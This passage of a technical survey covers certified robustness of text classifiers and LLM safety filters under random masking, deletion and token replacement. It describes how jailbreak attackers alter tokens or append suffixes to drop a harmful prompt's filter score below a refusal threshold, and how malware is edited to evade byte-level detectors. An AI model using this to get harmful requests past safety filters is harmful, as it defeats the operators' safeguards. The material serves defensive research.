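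Ye and colleagues suggest adding a marker for unknown words to every synonym list, but they call this naive and leave better solutions to later work. SAFER builds its noise lists from chains of synonyms, so a marker shared by all lists would link the entire vocabulary into one group. The marker's noise list could then overlap with very few others, leaving hardly anything to certify. Text-CRS addresses the objection by covering more kinds of edit, and RanMASK does so by hiding words instead of using synonym lists.

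Longer lists would cover more attacks, but they would also allow more substitutions that change a sentence's meaning. CluCERT's example of an attack replaces "thoughtful" with "polite" in a sentence about an airline's response to delayed flights. A polite response may not be a thoughtful one, so a reader could reasonably judge the new sentence less positive. If the correct label has changed, a certificate guarantees that the model will get the altered sentence wrong. Counting the substituted words cannot detect this, because one substitution may reverse a sentence's meaning while twenty others preserve it.

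The papers reduce this risk by how they choose and rank synonyms. Ye and colleagues adjust the embeddings to move words with opposite meanings apart, because words like "good" and "bad" appear in similar contexts and would otherwise have similar embeddings. Text-CRS ranks synonyms so that a distant one counts for more than a close one, but the ranking does not depend on the rest of the sentence.

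Zhang and colleagues also used GPT-3.5 to check whether successful attacks had preserved the meaning of the original texts. Its output was yes for 73% of them on average, and for TextFooler the share ranged from 58% on AG News to 85% on IMDB. All these texts had already passed an automatic similarity check. Zeng and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which an altered text is not an adversarial example if human judges choose a different label or cannot decide.

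## Hiding or deleting words: guarantees against arbitrary edits

A defence needs no list of substitutes if the attacker's words rarely reach the model. Suppose a system makes many copies of a text, independently hides each word in each copy behind a mask marker with probability 0.9, and runs the model on the copies. About a tenth of the words stay visible, so most copies show few or none of the words an attacker has changed, whether those are synonyms, misspellings or nonsense.

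Masking fits the privacy definition with ε = 0. Let the attacker change r words, and hide the same positions in the original text and the attacked one. If all r changed words are among the hidden ones, the two masked copies are identical. This happens with probability 0.9^r, so the probability of any set of masked copies differs between the two texts by at most

δ = 1 − 0.9^r

which is the chance that at least one changed word stays visible. Take two labels and a top score of 0.95. Five changed words give δ = 0.41, which leaves the top label at least 54% of the votes. Six give δ = 0.47 and could leave it 48%, so the certificate covers five words.

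As with SAFER's synonym noise, this δ is exactly the total variation distance, and the scores alone cannot give a better certificate. Even a unanimous vote certifies only six words, since 0.9⁷ is below one half. A masking rate of 50% or less certifies nothing, because any given word stays visible in at least half of the copies.

### RanMASK and its published radii

In RanMASK, Zeng and colleagues keep a fixed number of words instead of deciding about each word separately. If the method keeps k of h words, then

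δ = 1 − C(h − r, k)/C(h, k)

For a 40-word text with four words kept, five changes give δ = 0.43 instead of 0.41, and the example still certifies five.

The published test multiplies δ by β, the share of copies that receive the top label among those that show a changed word. This is sound in principle, because an attack can only take away votes that the label had. But Zeng and colleagues replace β with the top score, a shortcut that CluCERT later adapted. With independent masking, the test would then certify the example against changes to six words, since 0.95 × 0.9⁶ is 0.505. If the model makes all its mistakes on copies that show none of those six words, the true β is 1 and an attack on them can succeed.

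The published radii also appear to be one word too high. The printed algorithm counts up from zero changes and returns the first number that fails the test, rather than the last that passes. With 40% of the words hidden, the paper's formula cannot certify even one change, yet the reported median is one. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) reran RanMASK on AG News topics in *CERT-ED*, a later paper on deleting words, and got medians exactly one lower at each hiding rate that both papers tested.

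| Words hidden | Accuracy, original | Median radius, original | Accuracy, rerun | Median radius, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2% | 1 | | |
| 60% | 95.7% | 2 | | |
| 80% | 92.0% | 3 | 93.9% | 2 |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 | 92.4% | 4 |
| 95% | 85.8% | 5 | 88.9% | 4 |

Topics can still be identified under heavy masking because many words in a sports report, for example, indicate its topic. Sentiment is more fragile. On the film-review sentences of SST-2, accuracy fell from 92.4% with 30% of the words hidden to 81.4% with 80% hidden, and to 49.6%, no better than guessing, with 90% hidden. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a text whose only positive word is "love". Once the masking rate passes 50%, most copies no longer contain that word, so the vote can't reliably identify the sentiment.

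Under the TextFooler attack, RanMASK with 90% masking had 55.1% accuracy on AG News, versus 15.8% for the undefended model. When Zeng and colleagues averaged raw scores instead of counting votes, accuracy under attack fell to 42.7%. This drop was much smaller than SAFER's, so RanMASK's resistance depends less on voting than SAFER's does.

*MaskPure* (2024) extends the method by filling the hidden words back in before classifying the text. It reports a median radius of one word on AG News with only 10% of the words hidden. At that rate, a changed word stays visible in 90% of the masked copies, so the masking argument gives no certificate. *RobustMask* (2025) extends random masking to models that rank documents.

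### Deleting words instead of hiding them

Masking assumes that words keep their positions, but inserting a word shifts all the later ones. Edit distance allows for such shifts. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another, so inserting one word gives a distance of 1.

*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) matches the noise to this distance by deleting each token with a fixed probability p and closing the gaps. A token is whatever unit the attacker edits, such as a word or a byte. The guarantee covers insertions, deletions and substitutions even though the noise only deletes, because it requires only that similar texts produce similar distributions of shortened texts.

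The proof matches the tokens that the two texts share. Suppose an attacker turns "the film was good" into "the new film was bad", at an edit distance of 2. Both texts contain the sequence "the film was". The original has one further word and the attacked text has two. If the noise deletes all the further words, what remains in either case is "the film was" with each word deleted at random with probability p. In general:

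1. After r edits, the tokens that the attacker left alone form a sequence common to both texts, and each text has at most r other tokens.
2. In either text, the noise deletes all of those other tokens with probability at least p^r.
3. When it does, the shortened text has the same distribution whichever text it came from.

The two distributions therefore share a part that has probability at least p^r. This gives ε = 0 and δ = 1 − p^r, the same δ as for masking. With two labels, the top label keeps its majority as long as its score pA exceeds 1/2 by more than δ. Solving for r and rounding down gives the published radius:

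r = ln(1.5 − pA) / ln p

With p = 0.9 and pA = 0.95, the formula gives 5.67, so it certifies five edits. This is the same number as in the masking example, but the attacker may now also insert and delete words.

Huang and colleagues keep the two texts' unmatched tokens apart in their proof, which gives more when an attacker is limited to one kind of edit. Let the original have *a* unmatched tokens and the attacked text *b*, and let q be the top label's share of the votes on random deletions of the common sequence. At the original, pA is at most p^a × q + 1 − p^a. At the attacked text, the score is at least p^b × q. Eliminating q gives

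score at x' ≥ p^(b − a) × (pA − 1 + p^a)

The example certifies up to 21 deletions if the attacker only deletes words (*b* = 0), and up to six insertions if the attacker only inserts them (*a* = 0). The formulas in the paper's table of radii count the edits that lead from the attacked text back to the original, so the row for insertions applies to an attacker who deletes. Applying that row to an attacker who inserts would wrongly suggest protection against 21 insertions, when the proof covers six.

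Unlike the masking bound, the deletion bound can be far from exact. Swapping two neighbouring words is an edit distance of 2, for which the formula gives δ = 0.19 at p = 0.9. But the swap can affect only the copies that keep both words, which make up 1% of the total. The worst-case method used for other kinds of noise would give a tighter bound, but it needs the probability of every possible shortened text. Huang and colleagues found these probabilities intractable to calculate, because many different deletions can produce the same shortened text.

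### Malware

Huang and colleagues tested RS-Del mainly on malware detection. They used MalConv, a neural network that reads a program file as a sequence of bytes and classifies the file as harmful or benign. Attackers evade such detectors by adding or rewriting bytes without breaking the program. The researchers trained MalConv on shortened files from two collections of Windows programs, Sleipnir2 and VTFeed.

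| Collection | Bytes deleted | Accuracy | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleipnir2 | none | 98.9% | none |
| | 90% | 97.1% | 6 bytes |
| | 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes |
| | 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes |
| | 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes |
| VTFeed | none | 98.9% | none |
| | 97% | 92.1% | 22 bytes |
| | 99% | 86.9% | 68 bytes |

The medians are almost as large as the method allows. With 99.5% deletion, even a unanimous vote certifies only 138 bytes, so raising the median much would require more deletion. At 99.5%, the smoothed model classified 91% of files correctly with a certificate of at least 128 bytes for each. Huang and colleagues also ran a set of hand-written detection rules on a sample of files, and fewer than 128 bytes triggered 83% of the matches. An attacker could escape most of those rules with an edit that the certificate covers.

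But 137 bytes is only about 0.06% of the median file, and some published attacks make millions of edits. In tests of six attacks with no limit on edits, four went well beyond the certified distance. Even so, four of the six succeeded less often against RS-Del than against the undefended model. One of these, which had no previously known defence, had its success rate fall by 20 points.

The designer can enlarge the radius for harmful files by requiring fewer votes for the verdict "harmful" and more for "benign". A larger radius matters most for these files, because few attackers want a harmless file to look harmful. This change raised the median radius for harmful files to as much as 582 bytes, with the same accuracy. By the radius formula, a radius that large requires flagging a file when only about 5% of its shortened copies are classified as harmful. The designer can also delete whole machine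 instructions instead of bytes, and the radius is then measured in edited instructions.

### Several labels and ordinary text

CERT-ED carries the deletion method over to text with any number of labels. RS-Del's certificate required the top label to keep half the votes, which wastes part of its lead when several weaker labels share the rest. CERT-ED compares the top score pA with the runner-up's score pB instead. Since an attack can lower one by δ and raise the other by δ, the prediction is safe if

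pA − pB > 2(1 − p^r)

This is PixelDP's test with ε = 0. With p = 0.9 and scores of 0.65 and 0.10, it certifies three edits, compared with one under the majority rule.

Huang and colleagues tested CERT-ED with RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, on AG News and four collections of longer texts. These were IMDB film reviews, SpamAssassin emails, and two sets of news articles, LUN and SatNews, where the task is to spot unreliable or satirical articles. Each cell gives accuracy, then the median number of certified word edits.

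| Dataset | Average words | No deletion | 80% deleted | 90% deleted | 95% deleted | 99% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 | 94.8% | 93.3%, 2 | 91.7%, 3 | 87.8%, 3 | 25.1%, 0 |
| IMDB | 231 | 93.5% | 89.6%, 1 | 88.3%, 2 | 85.6%, 3 | 68.0%, 6 |
| SpamAssassin | 228 | 98.0% | 97.8%, 3 | 97.8%, 6 | 97.8%, 10 | 84.2%, 25 |
| LUN | 270 | 99.2% | 98.9%, 3 | 98.3%, 6 | 96.1%, 10 | 86.9%, 19 |
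| SatNews | 385 | 94.2% | 95.6%, 2 | 93.2%, 5 | 92.1%, 8 | 85.8%, 16 |

At 99% deletion, about two thirds of the copies of a 38-word news item are empty, and for those the model can only guess among four topics. Factors other than length also matter. Film reviews and emails have nearly the same average length, but at 95% deletion the emails lose almost no accuracy and get more than three times the radius. Signs of spam recur throughout an email, while a review's verdict may depend on a few words.

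For sentiment, a guarantee against arbitrary edits isn't clearly desirable. The RS-Del paper notes that "He likes cat" is one substitution away from both "He loves cat" and "He hates cat". A certificate of radius 1 around "He likes cat" requires the model to give all three sentences the same label, so at least one label must be wrong. These guarantees suit spam and fake news detection better, because changing a few words rarely turns a fraudulent email into an honest one.

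When CERT-ED deletes words at the same rate that RanMASK masks them, the two certify similar numbers of changes, but CERT-ED's include insertions and deletions. CERT-ED was also more accurate on the four datasets with longer texts, and about three times as fast because the model reads only the words that remain. RanMASK, whose markers preserve the length of the text and the position of each word, did better on AG News. Huang and colleagues calculate that Text-CRS, which adds separate noise for each kind of edit, certifies an edit distance of zero for any text longer than two words, so it does not guarantee robustness to even one arbitrary edit.

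The results against attacks were less clear. With 90% deletion or masking, CERT-ED did better than RanMASK on every dataset, by up to 9 points, against the three attacks that substitute words or alter characters. It did worse on AG News and IMDB against two attacks that also insert words. On AG News, for example, 67.9% of its predictions survived an attack called Clare, compared with 77.3% for RanMASK. Huang and colleagues counted an attack as failed if it had not succeeded within ten minutes, which favours the slower defence. Clare had time for an average of 8,891 queries to CERT-ED but only 4,253 to RanMASK.

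### A deletion rate that depends on length

At high deletion rates, the largest radius the method can certify is about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the share of words kept. Dividing both sides by the length of the text shows that the largest certifiable share of changed words is about 0.69 divided by the number of words the model reads. Certifying changes to a tenth of a text therefore leaves the model about seven words to read, whether the text has 50 words or 5,000. The same rule applies to the malware results, where the model read about 1,200 bytes of a typical file at 99.5% deletion, which allows a certificate for changes to 0.06% of the file.

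A fixed rate suits texts of mixed lengths badly. With 90% deletion, a 30-word review shrinks to three words and a 670-word review to 67. The long review could lose far more and still be readable, but its certificate can't exceed six edits, the same limit as for the short one. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, keep roughly the same number of words from every text instead. Their deletion rate for a text of n words is

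max(p₀, 1 − k/n)

where p₀ is a minimum rate and k is the number of words to keep. They set k so that a text of average length gets about the rate p₀. For reviews from Yelp, which average 134 words, a minimum of 90% gives k = 13. The rate for the 670-word review is then 98.1%, at which a unanimous vote can certify up to 35 substitutions. The 30-word review stays at 90%, because keeping 13 of its words would mean a rate of 57%, too low to certify more than one substitution.

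The earlier proof needs changing because inserting or deleting a word changes the text's length, and therefore the deletion rate. Both inputs can yield the same shortened texts from their common sequence, but with different probabilities. The ratio of these probabilities depends only on how many of the common words survive. Huang and colleagues therefore sort the outcomes by that number and find the worst case by filling them in order, much as Lee and colleagues did for categories. The calculation needs only the text's length and the numbers of insertions, deletions and substitutions, so a program can check every combination for each radius.

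A second version, AdaptDel+, divides the training texts into groups by length. For each group, it searches for the number of words to keep that gives the largest radius at an acceptable accuracy. Huang and colleagues tested both versions on Yelp, SpamAssassin, IMDB and LUN. The mean certified radius was on average more than 50% larger than with the earlier methods, and accuracy was at most about two points lower. The gains were largest for long texts and smaller on Yelp, where the model predicts one of five ratings.

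| Method | Accuracy | Mean certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 69.3% | none |
| RanMASK, 90% | 57.2% | 0.61 |
| CERT-ED, 90% | 58.6% | 0.75 |
| AdaptDel, minimum 90% | 57.0% | 0.99 |
| AdaptDel+ | 56.2% | 0.77 |

A wrong prediction counts as a radius of zero in these means. AdaptDel's mean radius was a third higher than CERT-ED's, but the noise lowered every method's accuracy by more than ten points, and the average guarantee covered less than one edited word.

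## A bounded score on a text prompt: certificates for language models

Safety filters for chatbots take text as input and produce real-valued scores. The operator passes each prompt to a detector, often a language model itself, which scores how harmful the request is. The chatbot refuses any prompt that scores above a threshold. An attacker who wants a harmful answer changes a few tokens (words or parts of words) until the score drops below the threshold. A certificate for the filter must bound how far the mean score can fall when the attacker changes a given number of tokens.

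*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) derives the tightest limit obtainable from the mean score alone. It builds on Lee and colleagues' worst-case argument for classifiers, which sorts noisy inputs by likelihood ratio. The argument also applies to scores because, as Zargarbashi and colleagues note, smoothing certifies the average of any bounded function. A vote is the special case where the function returns only 0 or 1.

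### The worst case as a knapsack

Let m be the detector's mean score over noisy copies of the original prompt x, with every score between 0 and 1. The certificate is the lowest mean at x' that any detector with mean m at x could have. Chen and colleagues treat the search for this detector as a knapsack problem. Each possible noisy text z is an item with weight P(z | x) and value P(z | x'), and its score is the fraction of the item that goes into the knapsack. The total weight must equal m, and the total value should be as small as possible. The solution takes four steps:

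1. List the noisy texts with their probabilities under x and under x'.
2. Sort them by the ratio P(z | x') / P(z | x), smallest first.
3. Give a score of 1 to the texts in that order until their probabilities under x add up to m. The last text usually gets a fraction, and all later ones get 0.
4. Multiply each score by the text's probability under x' and add up the results.

No other assignment with mean m at x gives a lower mean at x'. Suppose one text has a ratio of 2 and a score above 0, while another has a ratio of 0.5 and a score below 1. Shifting 0.01 of the mean at x from the first text to the second leaves m unchanged but lowers the mean at x' by 0.01 × (2 − 0.5), or 0.015. Every assignment except the sorted one allows such a shift. Since a detector could have the sorted scores, no better bound follows from m alone.

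Chen and colleagues estimate m by sampling, so they use its lower confidence limit. This is safe because the worst-case mean never rises when m falls.

### One changed token

In this example, the vocabulary has ten words, and the noise keeps each token with probability 0.2 and otherwise replaces it with one of the other nine. If the attacker changes one token, the noisy texts fall into the same three groups as records with one changed category. The mean score at x is 0.95.

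| Noisy value of the changed token | Probability from x | Probability from x' | Worst-case score | Share of mean at x | Share of mean at x' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original word | 0.200 | 0.089 | 1 | 0.200 | 0.089 |
| Any of the other eight | 0.711 | 0.711 | 1 | 0.711 | 0.711 |
| The attacker's word | 0.089 | 0.200 | 0.44 | 0.039 | 0.0875 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | | 0.95 | 0.8875 |

The attack can therefore lower the mean by 0.0625, to about 0.89, just as it could lower a label's share of the votes for a record. If the detector scores prompts from 0 to 100 instead, these numbers are all 100 times larger, and the mean can fall by 6.25 points, from 95 to 88.75.

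Filling the groups in the opposite order shows how far an attack can raise the mean. On the 0–100 scale, a mean of 50 can rise to at most 61.1. This limit depends on the scores having a maximum. If they have a minimum of 0 but no maximum, the worst-case detector gives nonzero scores only to texts in the third group. The attack makes those texts 2.25 times as likely, so the mean can reach 112.5.

That limit is still finite, but only because this noise can turn any text into any other. Masking noise gives no finite limit, because the attacked prompt produces copies that show the attacker's word, which the original prompt never produces, and the scores of those copies could be arbitrarily high. If the scores also have no minimum, neither noise gives a finite limit, because very low scores on some texts can offset very high scores on others without changing the mean at x. A detector that returns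 unbounded raw scores therefore needs a cut-off, or a conversion to probabilities, before averaging.

If the detector answers only yes or no, the score of 0.44 in the table is impossible. Each text must then go into the knapsack whole or stay out, which makes this a 0–1 knapsack problem. The selected texts need a total probability of at least m, because there may be no selection that adds up to exactly m. The resulting bound is never looser and can be tighter. For a one-word prompt, failing to flag even one of the ten words lowers a yes-or-no detector's mean to 0.911 or less. A detector with a mean of at least 0.95 must therefore flag all ten, so no attack can change its answer.

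With 20 words, however, there are 10²⁰ noisy texts, and some selection comes so close to 0.95 that the advantage nearly disappears. The exact calculation can also take exponential time, so Chen and colleagues use the fractional version for all their results. The 0–1 version requires the detector to always give the same answer for the same noisy text, which rules out detectors that sample their answers.

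### A threshold of 1 in 22,000

The ten-word vocabulary understates how much an attack can lower the mean. Suppose instead that the noise changes each token with probability 0.1 and picks the replacement from about 50,000 tokens. Where x and x' differ, the original token remains in 90% of the noisy copies of x but almost never appears in those of x'. Changing one token could therefore lower a mean of 0.95 to 0.05, and changing two could lower it to almost zero. Masking each token with probability 0.1 gives nearly the same result. The mean can then fall by up to δ, which is 0.9 for one changed token and 0.99 for two.

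A majority vote certifies nothing at such low noise rates. Heavier noise would destroy the few words that make a short request harmful, so Chen and colleagues lower the threshold instead. Their filter treats a prompt as harmful if its mean score reaches 0.000046, or about 1 alarm per 22,000 noisy copies. They chose this value by testing harmless prompts. If 100,000 noisy copies of a prompt cause no alarm, its true alarm rate is below 0.000046 with 99% confidence. But they had no separate set of harmless prompts to check the threshold on, so the filter's false-alarm rate in use is unknown.

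Even with this threshold, certifying each further token requires a much higher mean. At 10% noise, a mean of 0.99 certifies one changed token, 0.999 certifies two and 0.9999 certifies three. Raising the threshold quickly removes the guarantee, as these averages over three detectors show.

| Threshold | Mean radius, masking | Mean radius, random replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000046 | 1.64 | 1.63 |
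| 0.001 | 1.15 | 1.11 |
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

### Certified tokens and suffixes

Chen and colleagues tested the method on 50 harmful requests from the public AdvBench collection. A model trained to repair damaged text first restores each noisy copy, and an ordinary language model then answers "safe" or "unsafe". All the language models used for this second step are now several generations old. The table gives the average number of changes certified at 10% noise.

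| Detector | Tokens, random replacement | Tokens, masking | Characters, random replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 1.02 | 1.00 | 2.25 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.86 | 1.92 | 3.24 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.54 | 1.82 | 3.16 |
| GPT-4o | 2.02 | 2.00 | 3.84 |
| Limit set by meaning | 2.12 | 2.12 | 4.04 |

The last row estimates the largest radius that makes sense. For each request, Chen and colleagues marked the smallest set of tokens whose removal would make it harmless. An attacker who replaces all of them no longer has a harmful request, so a correct filter should stay robust to one change fewer than the number of marked tokens. By this estimate, the GPT-4o detector is close to the limit. When GPT-4o repaired the masked texts for the Llama-3-8B detector, the radius rose to 2.76, above the limit. GPT-4o can reconstruct a harmful-sounding request from context after the harmful words are gone, so the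 filter keeps flagging requests that may have become harmless.

For longer prompts, the noise becomes the main constraint. Repeating each request five times raises the limit set by meaning to 14.6 tokens, but the certified radius with 25% masking reaches only 6.84. At that masking rate, the noise hides eight given tokens together in only 1 in 65,536 copies, which is below the threshold, so no prompt, however long, can get a radius above seven.

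Many attacks leave the request unchanged and append a suffix of odd-looking tokens. For these, Chen and colleagues append 20 copies of a padding string and apply 25% noise to everything after the tenth token. The Llama-3-8B detector then gets an average radius of 6.41 tokens with random replacement and 6.57 with masking. The radius is the number of tokens an attacker may replace within the noisy region. The paper does not certify the length of a suffix that an attacker may add.

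With 100% noise, the radius in this test becomes infinite because the filter in effect reads only the first ten tokens. It would then also ignore suffixes that change a prompt's meaning. Chen and colleagues give the example of a request for bomb-making instructions followed by "Do not answer this". A reader could reasonably consider the combined prompt harmless.

Each certificate takes one million noisy runs, and computing all of them took about two weeks on eight H800 GPUs. Reducing this to 10,000 runs per prompt lowers the mean radius for masking from 1.64 to 1.39. Running only the filter, without computing certificates, would still take about 100,000 runs per incoming prompt to detect an alarm rate of 1 in 22,000 with 99% confidence.

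The same bound applies to a chatbot's answers if a judge marks each one as safe (1) or unsafe (0). A near-zero threshold is useless here because it would guarantee only a 1-in-22,000 chance of a safe answer. With 10% masking, changing a single token reduces the guarantee to a 10% chance of a safe answer, even if the chatbot answers every noisy copy of the original prompt safely.

### Other certificates for prompts and answers

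Some recent papers report much larger radii or need far fewer runs, but their guarantees are weaker or mistaken. In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) hide random tokens in the user's part of a prompt and take a majority vote on whether Llama-3-8B refuses. They use 100,000 runs and about 450 GPU-hours for the full set of certificates, and report average radii of 14 to 15 tokens when 70% of the tokens are visible.

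Their own proof rules this out. It requires the winning label's lead to exceed 2(1 − ρ), where ρ is the probability that all the changed tokens stay hidden. For one changed token ρ is 0.3, so the lead would have to exceed 1.4. No lead can exceed 1, so the correct radius is zero. The printed theorem and algorithm mistakenly use 1 − 2ρ, but even that easier test would certify at most about seven changed tokens.

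The guarantee in *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (Kumarappan and Mehrotra, 2025) needs only about ten runs. It applies to SmoothLLM, a defence that alters random characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote over the responses. SmoothLLM's original guarantee assumed that an attack always fails once the noise has altered k characters of the attacker's suffix. In tests on two 7-billion-parameter models, Kumarappan and Mehrotra found that the attack success rate declined gradually with such changes instead of dropping to zero. They therefore allow a small success rate, such as 5% after six altered characters, and calculate the probability that the vote blocks the attack.

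The result is a forecast for a particular kind of attack rather than a certificate in the usual sense, because that success rate comes from tests of known attacks and the threat model assumes an attacker who does not adapt to the defence. An attacker who searched for suffixes that survive character changes would violate this assumption.

Conversations add another difficulty because the attacker gets a new chance with every message. If each turn stays safe with a probability of at least 95%, multiplying these probabilities gives a lower bound on the chance that the whole conversation stays safe of only 60% after ten turns and 8% after fifty. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) improves on this by sorting conversation states into clusters and separately bounding the risk of staying in a cluster and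 of moving between clusters. In the paper's numerical example, the bound for 20 turns rises from 12% to 24%.

Their experiments allow edits of five characters per message and use 100 noisy runs per cluster. Even if all 100 runs are safe, they establish a safety rate of only about 97% at 95% confidence, which multiplies to 55% over 20 turns. The method can also use a lower limit on how well safety persists from one turn to the next. That limit should hold for every attacker, but Liu and colleagues estimate it by sampling, so the result isn't a proven worst case.

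Two other approaches change what the certificate covers. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) sorts a model's free-text answers into classes and certifies them against changes to an accompanying image, but not to the text. Standard certification takes tens to hundreds of thousands of runs per input, and the paper studies how the radius shrinks with fewer runs. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) does not use token distances. It checks regions of a safety classifier's internal representations that correspond to harmful content, and it found gaps in every classifier it tested, including one based on Llama-3.1-8B. These gaps are a warning, but a point inside one need not correspond to any text an attacker could write.

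### Robustness and security

In their 2025 position paper, Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security. They point out that an attacked input can also have a certificate, that certified radii can be too small to rule out imperceptible attacks, and that attackers may use a different distance measure from the certificate's. Papers also rarely compare how much computation methods need in a way that helps operators choose one. Certificates can help attackers by showing them where not to search, so Cullen and colleagues would reveal them only to trusted users. Their main worry is "security theater", in which operators neglect other protections because they have been promised a "guarantee".

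Much of this holds for safety filters. A radius of two tokens is small when standard suffix attacks add 20, and a filter that needs 100,000 runs per prompt is impractical for most chatbots. Attackers have no reason to limit themselves to replacing tokens. Random deletion would also cover inserted words, but a paraphrase or a long role-playing scenario can change nearly every word without changing the request. Chen and colleagues say their guarantees do not cover insertions, deletions, or long, human-written attacks.

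An operator sees only the prompt that arrives. If an attacker has already altered it to push its score below the threshold, the verdict "safe" may be stable too. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem in their tests by starting from 50 requests known to be harmful. Their results show how the filter treats small variations of those requests, but an operator can't use these results to tell whether a new prompt is a harmful one in disguise.

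The best reply to the position paper appeared before it, in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023). They treat robustness to small changes as a minimum requirement for models in security-critical uses. They argue that a simple distance is a necessary starting point because nobody can formally define when two inputs mean the same thing. A certificate also ends the contest between attackers and defenders within its radius. This matters especially for randomized filters, because noise makes successful attacks harder to find. Chen and colleagues therefore regard a failed attack on such a filter as weak evidence of robustness.

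Cullen and colleagues accept that partial protection has value, but doubt that operators will treat it as partial. They object more to how certificates are used than to the proofs, and a minimum requirement is still worth checking even if meeting it does not make a system secure. For text, however, this minimum is low. On short requests, the GPT-4o detector nearly reaches the limit set by meaning, so a better proof could add little, and protection against paraphrases has to come from another distance measure or another defence. The worry about false confidence is also justified, because an operator who relied on the radius of more than 14 tokens published by Cheng and colleagues would have no guarantee against even one changed token.
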